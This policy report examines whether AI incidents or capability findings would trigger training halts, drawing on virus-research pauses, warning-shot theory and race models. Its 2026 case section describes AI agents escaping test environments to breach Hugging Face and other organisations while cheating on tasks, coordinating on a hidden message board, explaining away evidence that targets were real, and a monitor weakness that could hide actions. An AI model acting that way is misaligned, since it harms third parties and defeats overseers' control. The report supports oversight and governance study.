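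On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new funds for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. government, 2014). It asked other researchers, including those without government money, to pause such work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

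The government planned six months of expert deliberation and three months of writing a new policy. The advisory panel delivered its recommendations after about 19 months, and the health department took about 19 more to adopt its policy. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* lifted the pause for NIH on 19 December 2017. By then the pause had lasted more than three years and, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, had stopped 21 projects.

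Both pauses in virus research lasted longer than planned because they were meant to continue until someone worked out how to resume safely. An AI training halt that ended on the same condition would last as long as the policymaking took, regardless of when the parties expected it to end. Drafting the conditions for resuming before the halt began would shorten it.

### Defining the dangerous experiment

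The policy that replaced the funding pause required officials to review certain experiments before paying for them. Epstein calls the description of those experiments the "trigger". The history of that description resembles the debate over compute and capability thresholds for AI.

The first US framework, issued in February 2013, covered only H5N1. Within weeks, people in China began dying of another bird flu, H7N9, and officials extended the framework to H7N9 in August. In 2016 the advisory panel recommended replacing the list of viruses with a review of any experiment reasonably expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whatever organism the scientists had started with.

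Some researchers objected that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce, since otherwise there would be no need to do it. Epstein replied that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have begun. Rules for dangerous research have to rely on expectations. A policy issued in 2024 treated an outcome as reasonably expected if relevant experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. This excluded results that were possible but highly unlikely, though officials still had to judge where the line was.

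The health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years under the broader definition, two of which the funding pause had already frozen. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the reviews were missing most of the research, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

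One NIH grant contained a much more precise trigger. It supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH had decided that the funding pause did not cover the project, but required the researchers to stop and report if a combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. Laboratories can measure growth, so this trigger did not depend on officials judging whether a virus was "highly virulent". But growth in a culture is only an indirect sign of danger to people, much as training compute is of what a model can do.

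The grant became notorious after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. NIH has said that the project could not have produced the pandemic virus, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin. Suspicion of a laboratory origin nevertheless revived interest in stricter rules.

### From a pause to a ban

In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research of this type. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that could significantly harm society, for example by making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

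Scientists whose federally funded work might unexpectedly meet the definition must stop at once and notify their funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This rule is close to an automatic capability trigger because a described result requires an immediate stop and a report by a deadline, although it relies on scientists to report themselves.

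The ban has large gaps. It does not cover private research without federal funding, and the policy states that stopping all such work would require a law from Congress. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) described that law as still outstanding. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy only "encourages" a global end to the research.

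In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that the country should invest in safer laboratories instead. The scientific dispute that began with Fouchier's ferret experiments has outlasted two pauses. Nearly fifteen years after he announced his results, one government has stopped funding the research, but no international agreement prohibits it.

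### Why some warnings lead to agreements

The political scientist John Kingdon explains policy change as the meeting of three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see that something is wrong because of an event or a statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of public opinion, changes of government and pressure from interest groups. When the three streams meet, a window for change opens, usually briefly, and someone Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur has to push a proposal through it.

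The ozone treaty fits this account well. The ozone hole made the problem vivid, and negotiators had already prepared a framework. The Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, supported a strong treaty after the scientific evidence persuaded Secretary of State George Shultz. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, brokered the compromises.

In 2012, flu researchers had no agreed policy for dealing with the problem they faced, but they had the idea of a pause. They modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to a report that CIDRAP cites. People can therefore adopt a temporary halt before permanent rules are ready, if they already know what to stop.

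Analysts of warning shots have also drawn five conditions from historical cases. An event is more likely to lead to an international agreement if:

1. an institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists;
2. the cause is clear;
3. the harm crosses borders;
4. governments' political incentives favour cooperation;
5. a workable solution is ready.

Three Mile Island did not meet the third condition, and no treaty followed. Chernobyl met all five, even during the Cold War, partly because the Soviet leadership was becoming more open. The virus pauses also fit this pattern. Nobody doubted who had made the ferret viruses, but they had harmed no one, and countries disagreed about how to contain them. As a result, scientists paused the research themselves, but states reached no agreement.

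Other cases fit these conditions less well. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole, so the second condition was only partly met. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, and the United States and China were hostile to each other throughout the pandemic, yet members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025. The agreement took more than three years to negotiate, lacks direct enforcement and does not include the United States. The conditions may therefore matter more for the speed and strength of an agreement than for whether governments reach one.

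After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, governments adopted only a non-binding action plan, even though the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the IAEA was available as a forum. Perhaps Chernobyl led to a binding agreement because it exposed an obvious missing rule that governments could easily accept, a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents. That duty already existed by 2011.

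The conditions also come largely from the cases they explain, so their fit with those cases is weak evidence that they would predict the next one. Political incentives are especially easy to identify once we know whether governments cooperated. The cases are also famous, often because they had consequences. Many forgotten accidents may have met most of the same conditions and led to nothing, in which case the conditions are less predictive than they appear.

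These cases are an imperfect guide to how governments would treat AI, because none involved a race to build a general-purpose technology. Flu researchers who paused risked losing time and publications, and CFC manufacturers could switch products. Neither group was giving up a technology that its government expected to transform the economy and the armed forces. Even so, the United States included a national-security exemption in its 2014 pause, and its 2026 policy offers faster review for research critical to national security.

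## Would a serious AI incident lead governments to halt training?

A serious AI incident would make a training halt easier to propose, but governments would also have less drastic options, such as withdrawing one product or paying for better defences. Without an agreed trigger, their choice would depend partly on the kind of incident and partly on whether they expected rivals to stop too.

### Why an incident might persuade people

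People find a danger easier to believe in once something like it has happened. Warnings alone have had limited effect. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) considers the statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public attention to that risk, but argues that talking directly about extinction will not build a mass movement.

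Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. In late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as grounds for worrying about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified.

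This evidence is only suggestive. No control group heard the old script in August, and Engagious had changed other parts of the message too. Most participants had not heard of the attack before the session, so the incident had not changed their views until somebody explained it. The measures in the script included government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch", but not a training halt. In the first round, participants had supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

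Polls do not show a clear jump in support for a halt after the summer's incidents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier polling in which about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause. It also cites a result in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans.

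The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) seems to point the other way. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, most of its 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. But they were choosing between several approaches, while the September poll asked about a single bill. The same person could easily prefer safety rules in June and support a pause in September without having changed their mind, so the polls can't show how much the incidents mattered. They do suggest that many Americans were open to a pause beforehand, so public opinion was probably not the main obstacle.

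An incident could still lead politicians to act on opinions voters already hold. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. That is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a frightening event would increase the pressure on governments. The pressure may not last long, so advocates want a plan ready before the event, including who will brief ministers in the first 72 hours and what they will ask for.

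Those advocates have to decide how alarming an event must be before they use the plan. If they demand a halt after every minor escape, officials will stop listening, as they would if a treaty trigger kept raising false alarms. But if they wait for a disaster, a halt may come too late to help. An agreed trigger would ease this problem, because the parties would have decided in calmer times which events justify a halt.

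### What makes a warning shot effective

Some researchers who favour an immediate halt have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot that would lead to effective limits on AI development:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what is known about AI.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
- Sudden: its effects arrive quickly enough for people to experience them as a single moment.
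- Unexpected: it falls outside what people had thought plausible, so they reconsider their beliefs.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, even if it did not.
- Producing backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, not enthusiastic about it.
- Response available: well-placed advocates have a legitimate policy ready, and easier policies have already failed.

Governments might halt training on weaker evidence that AI caused an incident than a treaty would require, since a public that wrongly blames AI for a blackout may still demand a halt.

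A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would meet several of the conditions, because it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected by most people. But investigators might never establish that AI was involved. They still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence would probably be the attacker's conversation with the chatbot, but a careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model whose developer keeps no logs. Even a company that had a record of the conversation might not recognise its importance, or might prefer to hide it.

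A pandemic might also fail to turn people against AI. Scientists would use AI to look for treatments, and developers could argue that the world needed better models to prepare for the next outbreak. Governments would be busy with hospitals and borders while AI development continued, so they could miss the chance to prevent a worse disaster.

An attack on critical infrastructure is easier to link to AI. Investigators may be able to recognise an AI agent by how fast it writes and changes code, and the developer may itself detect the misuse, as Anthropic did when state-linked hackers used Claude Code. Such an attack is also likely, since criminals and states were attacking infrastructure long before AI agents could help them. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers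 queued to panic-buy petrol.

But that history makes another attack less surprising. A gang that used Heron to cut off one city's electricity for an afternoon might get no more attention than the hackers who cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. That attack was technically more impressive than the one on Colonial Pipeline, but few people outside Ukraine and the security profession remember it. To change minds, an attack using Heron would have to do exceptional damage or reveal an ability that people didn't know AI had. Even then, many would conclude that the victims needed AI to defend themselves.

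The researchers who set out these conditions conclude that governments should not wait for a warning shot, because one that produces an adequate response may never come. This conclusion supports a policy they already favoured, and their assessments of each case are rough judgements. Some of the conditions may also be less necessary than they appear. Governments limited CFCs, for example, even though the damage to the ozone layer had built up slowly. The researchers have also not yet applied the conditions to an AI system that escapes human control, the scenario closest to the Hugging Face attack.

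### Responses that leave training untouched

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, describes how people get used to warnings. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people have paid little attention. Each case was easy to dismiss because the model misbehaved only some of the time and in an artificial setting. The next case was less newsworthy because something similar had already happened.

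A trigger with a fixed condition could counteract the public's tendency to lose interest in repeated incidents. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey and his colleagues found that people saw more urgency in a record of whether a lake froze each winter than in a gradually rising temperature curve. A trigger is similarly either met or not. People may lose interest by the tenth AI escape, but a treaty that requires a meeting after any escape would still require one. The parties could weaken the condition, but they would have to do so openly.

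Even if an incident alarms people, the developer can present it as a fault in one model. Research on news coverage suggests that the first two or three days largely determine whether the public sees an event as an isolated failure or as part of a wider problem. Heron's developer, for example, could truthfully blame the badly configured server. Unless somebody with access to the logs pointed out that Heron had escaped unprompted, repairing the server would seem to solve the problem.

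A repair may be the right response to an incident if engineers understand the fault. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Apollo 1, the American spacecraft whose crew died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers usually can't trace bad behaviour to a specific part of a model, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. An incident trigger could therefore allow training to continue if the developer could demonstrate the cause, and halt it if the developer could show only that the behaviour had become less frequent.

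A third possibility is that the public blames the attacker. If a hostile state used an AI model to attack a power grid during a military crisis, voters would probably be angrier at that state than at the model's developer. Their government would then be less willing to sign an agreement with the attacker, and might want more powerful AI of its own. The United States reacted similarly to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, spending heavily on science and education to catch up.

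Defence can become a reason for more AI development even when no rival state is involved. After criminals misuse a model, its developer can argue, often correctly, that the same abilities help protect computer networks. But existing models can provide that protection, and they would remain available during a training halt. A halt is harder to justify when attackers already have a model as good as the defenders' best, because the defenders can then argue that they need a better one.

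*If Anyone Builds It* uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that even an enormous shock may not produce the obvious reform. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet in August 2025 researchers around the world were still making viruses more dangerous, with few restrictions. The American funding ban of July 2026 weakens this example a little, but it came more than six years after the outbreak began and does not bind other countries.

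The same source also describes a response that went far beyond its cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A modest AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one. It could equally help officials who wanted a larger military AI programme.

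### Whether fear would slow a race

Governments might fully understand an incident and still keep training because they expect their rivals to. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) presents a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every cognitive task a person can. Tan uses the model to argue that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself.

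The first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost, I. With probability p the system is safe and the state wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D, including the one that held back. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the state that comes second: −(1 − p)D

Both expressions include the same term for catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The advantage of going first is therefore pV − I.

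Suppose that the investment costs 1, the prize is worth 5 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. Both states at first think a catastrophe would cause each of them a loss of 20, but an incident convinces them that the loss would be 50.

| What happens | Payoff before the incident | Payoff after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| This state deploys first | −1 | −7 |
| The rival deploys first | −4 | −10 |
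| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

A state without a rival would not deploy before or after the incident, since it would expect to lose. With a rival, each state is 3 points better off going first in both cases. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it covers prizes worth between 1.25 and 6.25 before the incident and extends to 13.75 afterward, so the states would race in more situations that they expect to end badly.

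The incident can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. For example, if a state gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%, it also sees going first as a way to prevent a worse catastrophe. The advantage of going first then rises from 7 points before the incident to 13 afterwards.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy, its rival will. The model covers a race already under way and has no strategy in which both states agree to stop. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model by RAND researchers, in which states decide beforehand whether to race, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's model also concerns the deployment of a finished system, whereas a training halt would apply earlier, when neither state has one.

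An incident might also change the states' estimate of the probability, p, that the system is safe. Tan concentrates on the cost of catastrophe, but the advantage of going first, pV − I, also shrinks as p falls. In the example, it disappears when p falls below 20%. A single accident would rarely make a government that pessimistic about its own programme, but a series of failures in different developers' models might.

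Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require each developer to deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. They could also agree to share the prize. In the example, before the incident, the loser would need to receive about 44% of the prize for both states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Governments would find it hard to promise this while competing for military advantage.

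Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But under a binding halt with inspections and penalties, a state that broke the agreement could lose more than it gained. Tan's argument is therefore stronger against relying on the shock of an incident alone to bring about a halt than against agreeing beforehand on what kind of incident would trigger one.

### When more danger favours a pause

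Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a model in which pausing reduces the danger. The model again has two states, but each chooses whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state develops superintelligence first and zero if a pausing state does. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, so C = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

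If its rival pauses, a state should pause too once C reaches:

(W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and q is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1, q = 0.5) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. A second formula gives a threshold of about 8.9, at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

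When C is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would rather pause if it could be sure that the other would too, so the obstacle is trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. An incident that raised both states' estimates of C from 1 to 3 would therefore move them from racing to a situation in which inspections could help them both pause.

The result changes when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause at C = 3 whatever its rival does. The rival should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. The same incident could therefore lead one government to stop and give the other a reason to continue.

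A "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a training halt, because a pausing state can still win the race. Careful development is easier for a government to accept than stopping for years. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can push governments towards short-term decisions. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

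Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, AI safety summits and the creation of safety institutes. These show growing concern, but a government can pay for an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be even 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good.

The two models differ mainly on whether one state's restraint can reduce the danger. A frightening incident gives a government little reason to stop if it is convinced that its rival will build the same system at the same risk regardless, but the same incident could be decisive if the government thinks its rival might stop too and can check whether it has. So an incident would probably have the most effect where governments had already built the means to inspect each other's data centres.

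### Whether test findings persuade better

Test results might convince some people who would not be moved by a disaster. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied what would change the minds of 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with each other.

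Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The typical sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the typical worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

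Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both the sceptical and the worried participants to find questions, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration of this kind. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without such a finding.

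Even so, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that this is unsurprising, because people who expected one answer to bring them much closer together would already disagree less.

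A positive finding would raise the typical sceptic's estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, while a series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage would raise it only to about 0.25%. One reason for the difference may be that a disaster caused by misuse shows only that AI is a dangerous tool, which a sceptic can accept without believing that it could escape human control. The test would provide evidence about that ability, which is what the two groups disagree on.

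The sceptics may also have expected governments to respond to so many deaths and thereby make a later catastrophe less likely. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the study reasoned similarly, saying they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. An incident could therefore change someone's views on policy even if it barely changed their estimate of the risk of extinction. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

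The study was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not select participants for their influence on government policy. Officials may react more like the people in the 2026 focus groups, who responded strongly to a story about a real attack. The Hugging Face case had some advantages of both kinds of evidence, since it began in a test of AI agents' capabilities and ended with a break-in at a real company.

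Another highly informative question for both groups in the study was whether their own peers would change their minds. A government's trusted advisers may therefore matter more than the incident itself. Before signing an agreement, negotiators could ask the most sceptical of those advisers which test result or event would convince them that training should stop, and write their answer into the agreement as a trigger. Those advisers would then find it harder to dismiss the condition once it was met.

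## What did the AI incidents and capability findings of 2026 lead to?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI held back work on a new model because of its hacking ability. These stops lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start again. The US government intervened once, in June, when it restricted access to two finished models, but the order did not affect training.

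Events in 2026 allow an uncontrolled comparison of incidents and capability findings as triggers. Only two companies account for the pauses below, the incidents and findings overlapped, and nobody can know what either company would have done without them.

| Date | Signal | Kind of signal | Who acted | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Test finding | US government | Access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5 | Up to 19 days |
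| 20 July | OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents | Incident during a test | OpenAI | Some runs of models with tools; reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks for the training |
| 23 July | Anthropic found signs that its models had reached the internet during tests | Incident during a test | Anthropic | Hacking tests; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
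| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had "Critical" hacking ability | Test finding | OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Varied by task |
| By 18 August | The break-in and the Astra finding together | Both | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| September | An OpenAI research model reached the internet | Incident | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
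| 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic's chief executive | None | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in a test environment designed to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and from 11 to 13 July they took control of servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by searching other companies' systems for answers to test tasks they could not solve. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

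Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI found out that its models were responsible on 20 July, a day after its security monitoring had raised an alarm, and said so publicly on 21 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

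OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and also found forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, so security staff closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the server. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board. The hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

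Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI isolated the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. It paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The isolated model was never intended for release, so this pause held back other models too, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme would require, but no competitor had to stop.

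OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The incident's most lasting result may be an internal rule for pausing activity. When the monitoring system raises an alert of the most severe kind, OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity that set it off unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule does not require them to pause the whole training programme. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers.

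### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. One model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

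Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might have remained unknown and so could not have triggered a halt.

The immediate cause was a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making models behave as intended. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed poor operational security, but also two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment,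 Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

This change of view matters for an incident trigger because a tendency to attack real targets might appear in the next model too, which is a much better reason to halt training than a test environment that engineers can quickly disconnect. If a treaty had required a final decision about the cause within days, the parties would have relied on Anthropic's first explanation.

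Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks for rewards. It used these weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

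The decision to stop the hacking tests exposes a conflict between incident triggers and capability triggers. After an incident like this, a developer has good reason to suspend dangerous tests, but a capability trigger depends on those tests. While they are suspended, a model could cross the threshold without anyone knowing. A treaty could address this by requiring developers to stop training any model they can't safely test.

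### Astra's hacking ability

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

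Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI acted before it had proof of danger, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, as the IDAIS scientists want.

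Within four weeks, on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Working with experts, the company had found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The confirmation did not lead to another pause. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August, and it now considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced hacking features initially limited to a small group of testers.

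The uncertain finding had therefore led to a pause, but the certain one came with a release. An if-then commitment should work this way if the safeguards are in fact ready. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

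OpenAI made these measurements itself, on a model it wanted to sell. If the Critical level had been a red line in a treaty, the 1 September finding would have required a halt regardless of how good the safeguards were.

### The September pause

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered both the training and internal use of frontier models and ended on 1 October. No other company pause that followed an incident or finding came as close to a training halt.

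Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. This was a more demanding condition for resuming than a fixed date, but OpenAI itself designed the test, made the repairs and decided they were good enough. The public got OpenAI's account of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

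A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this. In an international halt, other governments would probably refuse to let a developer resume training without an outside check of such fixes.

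The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The table therefore includes only incidents that became well known or led to a pause. A complete list might contain many similar incidents that didn't lead to a pause, so the table may overstate how often incidents lead to pauses.

### Tests that became incidents

The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases all began during tests of hacking ability. Each was both a test result, because it showed what a model could and would do, and an incident, because the models broke into real systems. Under a badly written treaty, such an event could set off neither the capability trigger nor the incident trigger, even though it might be expected to set off both.

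OpenAI's agents did not improve their test scores by attacking Hugging Face. Most already had the correct answer through cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly predicted that the grading program would also check how they had found it. A capability trigger tied to the scores would therefore not have registered the attack. An incident trigger would also miss it if the treaty excluded everything that happens during a test, which would be a broader exclusion than the one in California's SB 53. A treaty could close this gap by always counting harm outside the test environment as an incident.

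Both companies had switched off some of the safeguards they apply to public models, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three cases. This is a good argument against withdrawing the public versions, but a weaker one against halting training, because the danger arose in the companies' own research and testing, where those safeguards were missing.

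### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding as reasons for its August slowdown. By 30 July, a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach alone was therefore probably enough to start a pause. But OpenAI announced the hold on its largest run after both events, so there is no way to tell whether either alone would have caused it.

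The breach also gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to pause work, because the agents had broken into its own research cluster. Most companies would stop some work while they removed an intruder. The July pause is therefore only weak evidence that a developer would stop training if its models endangered other people but not the company.

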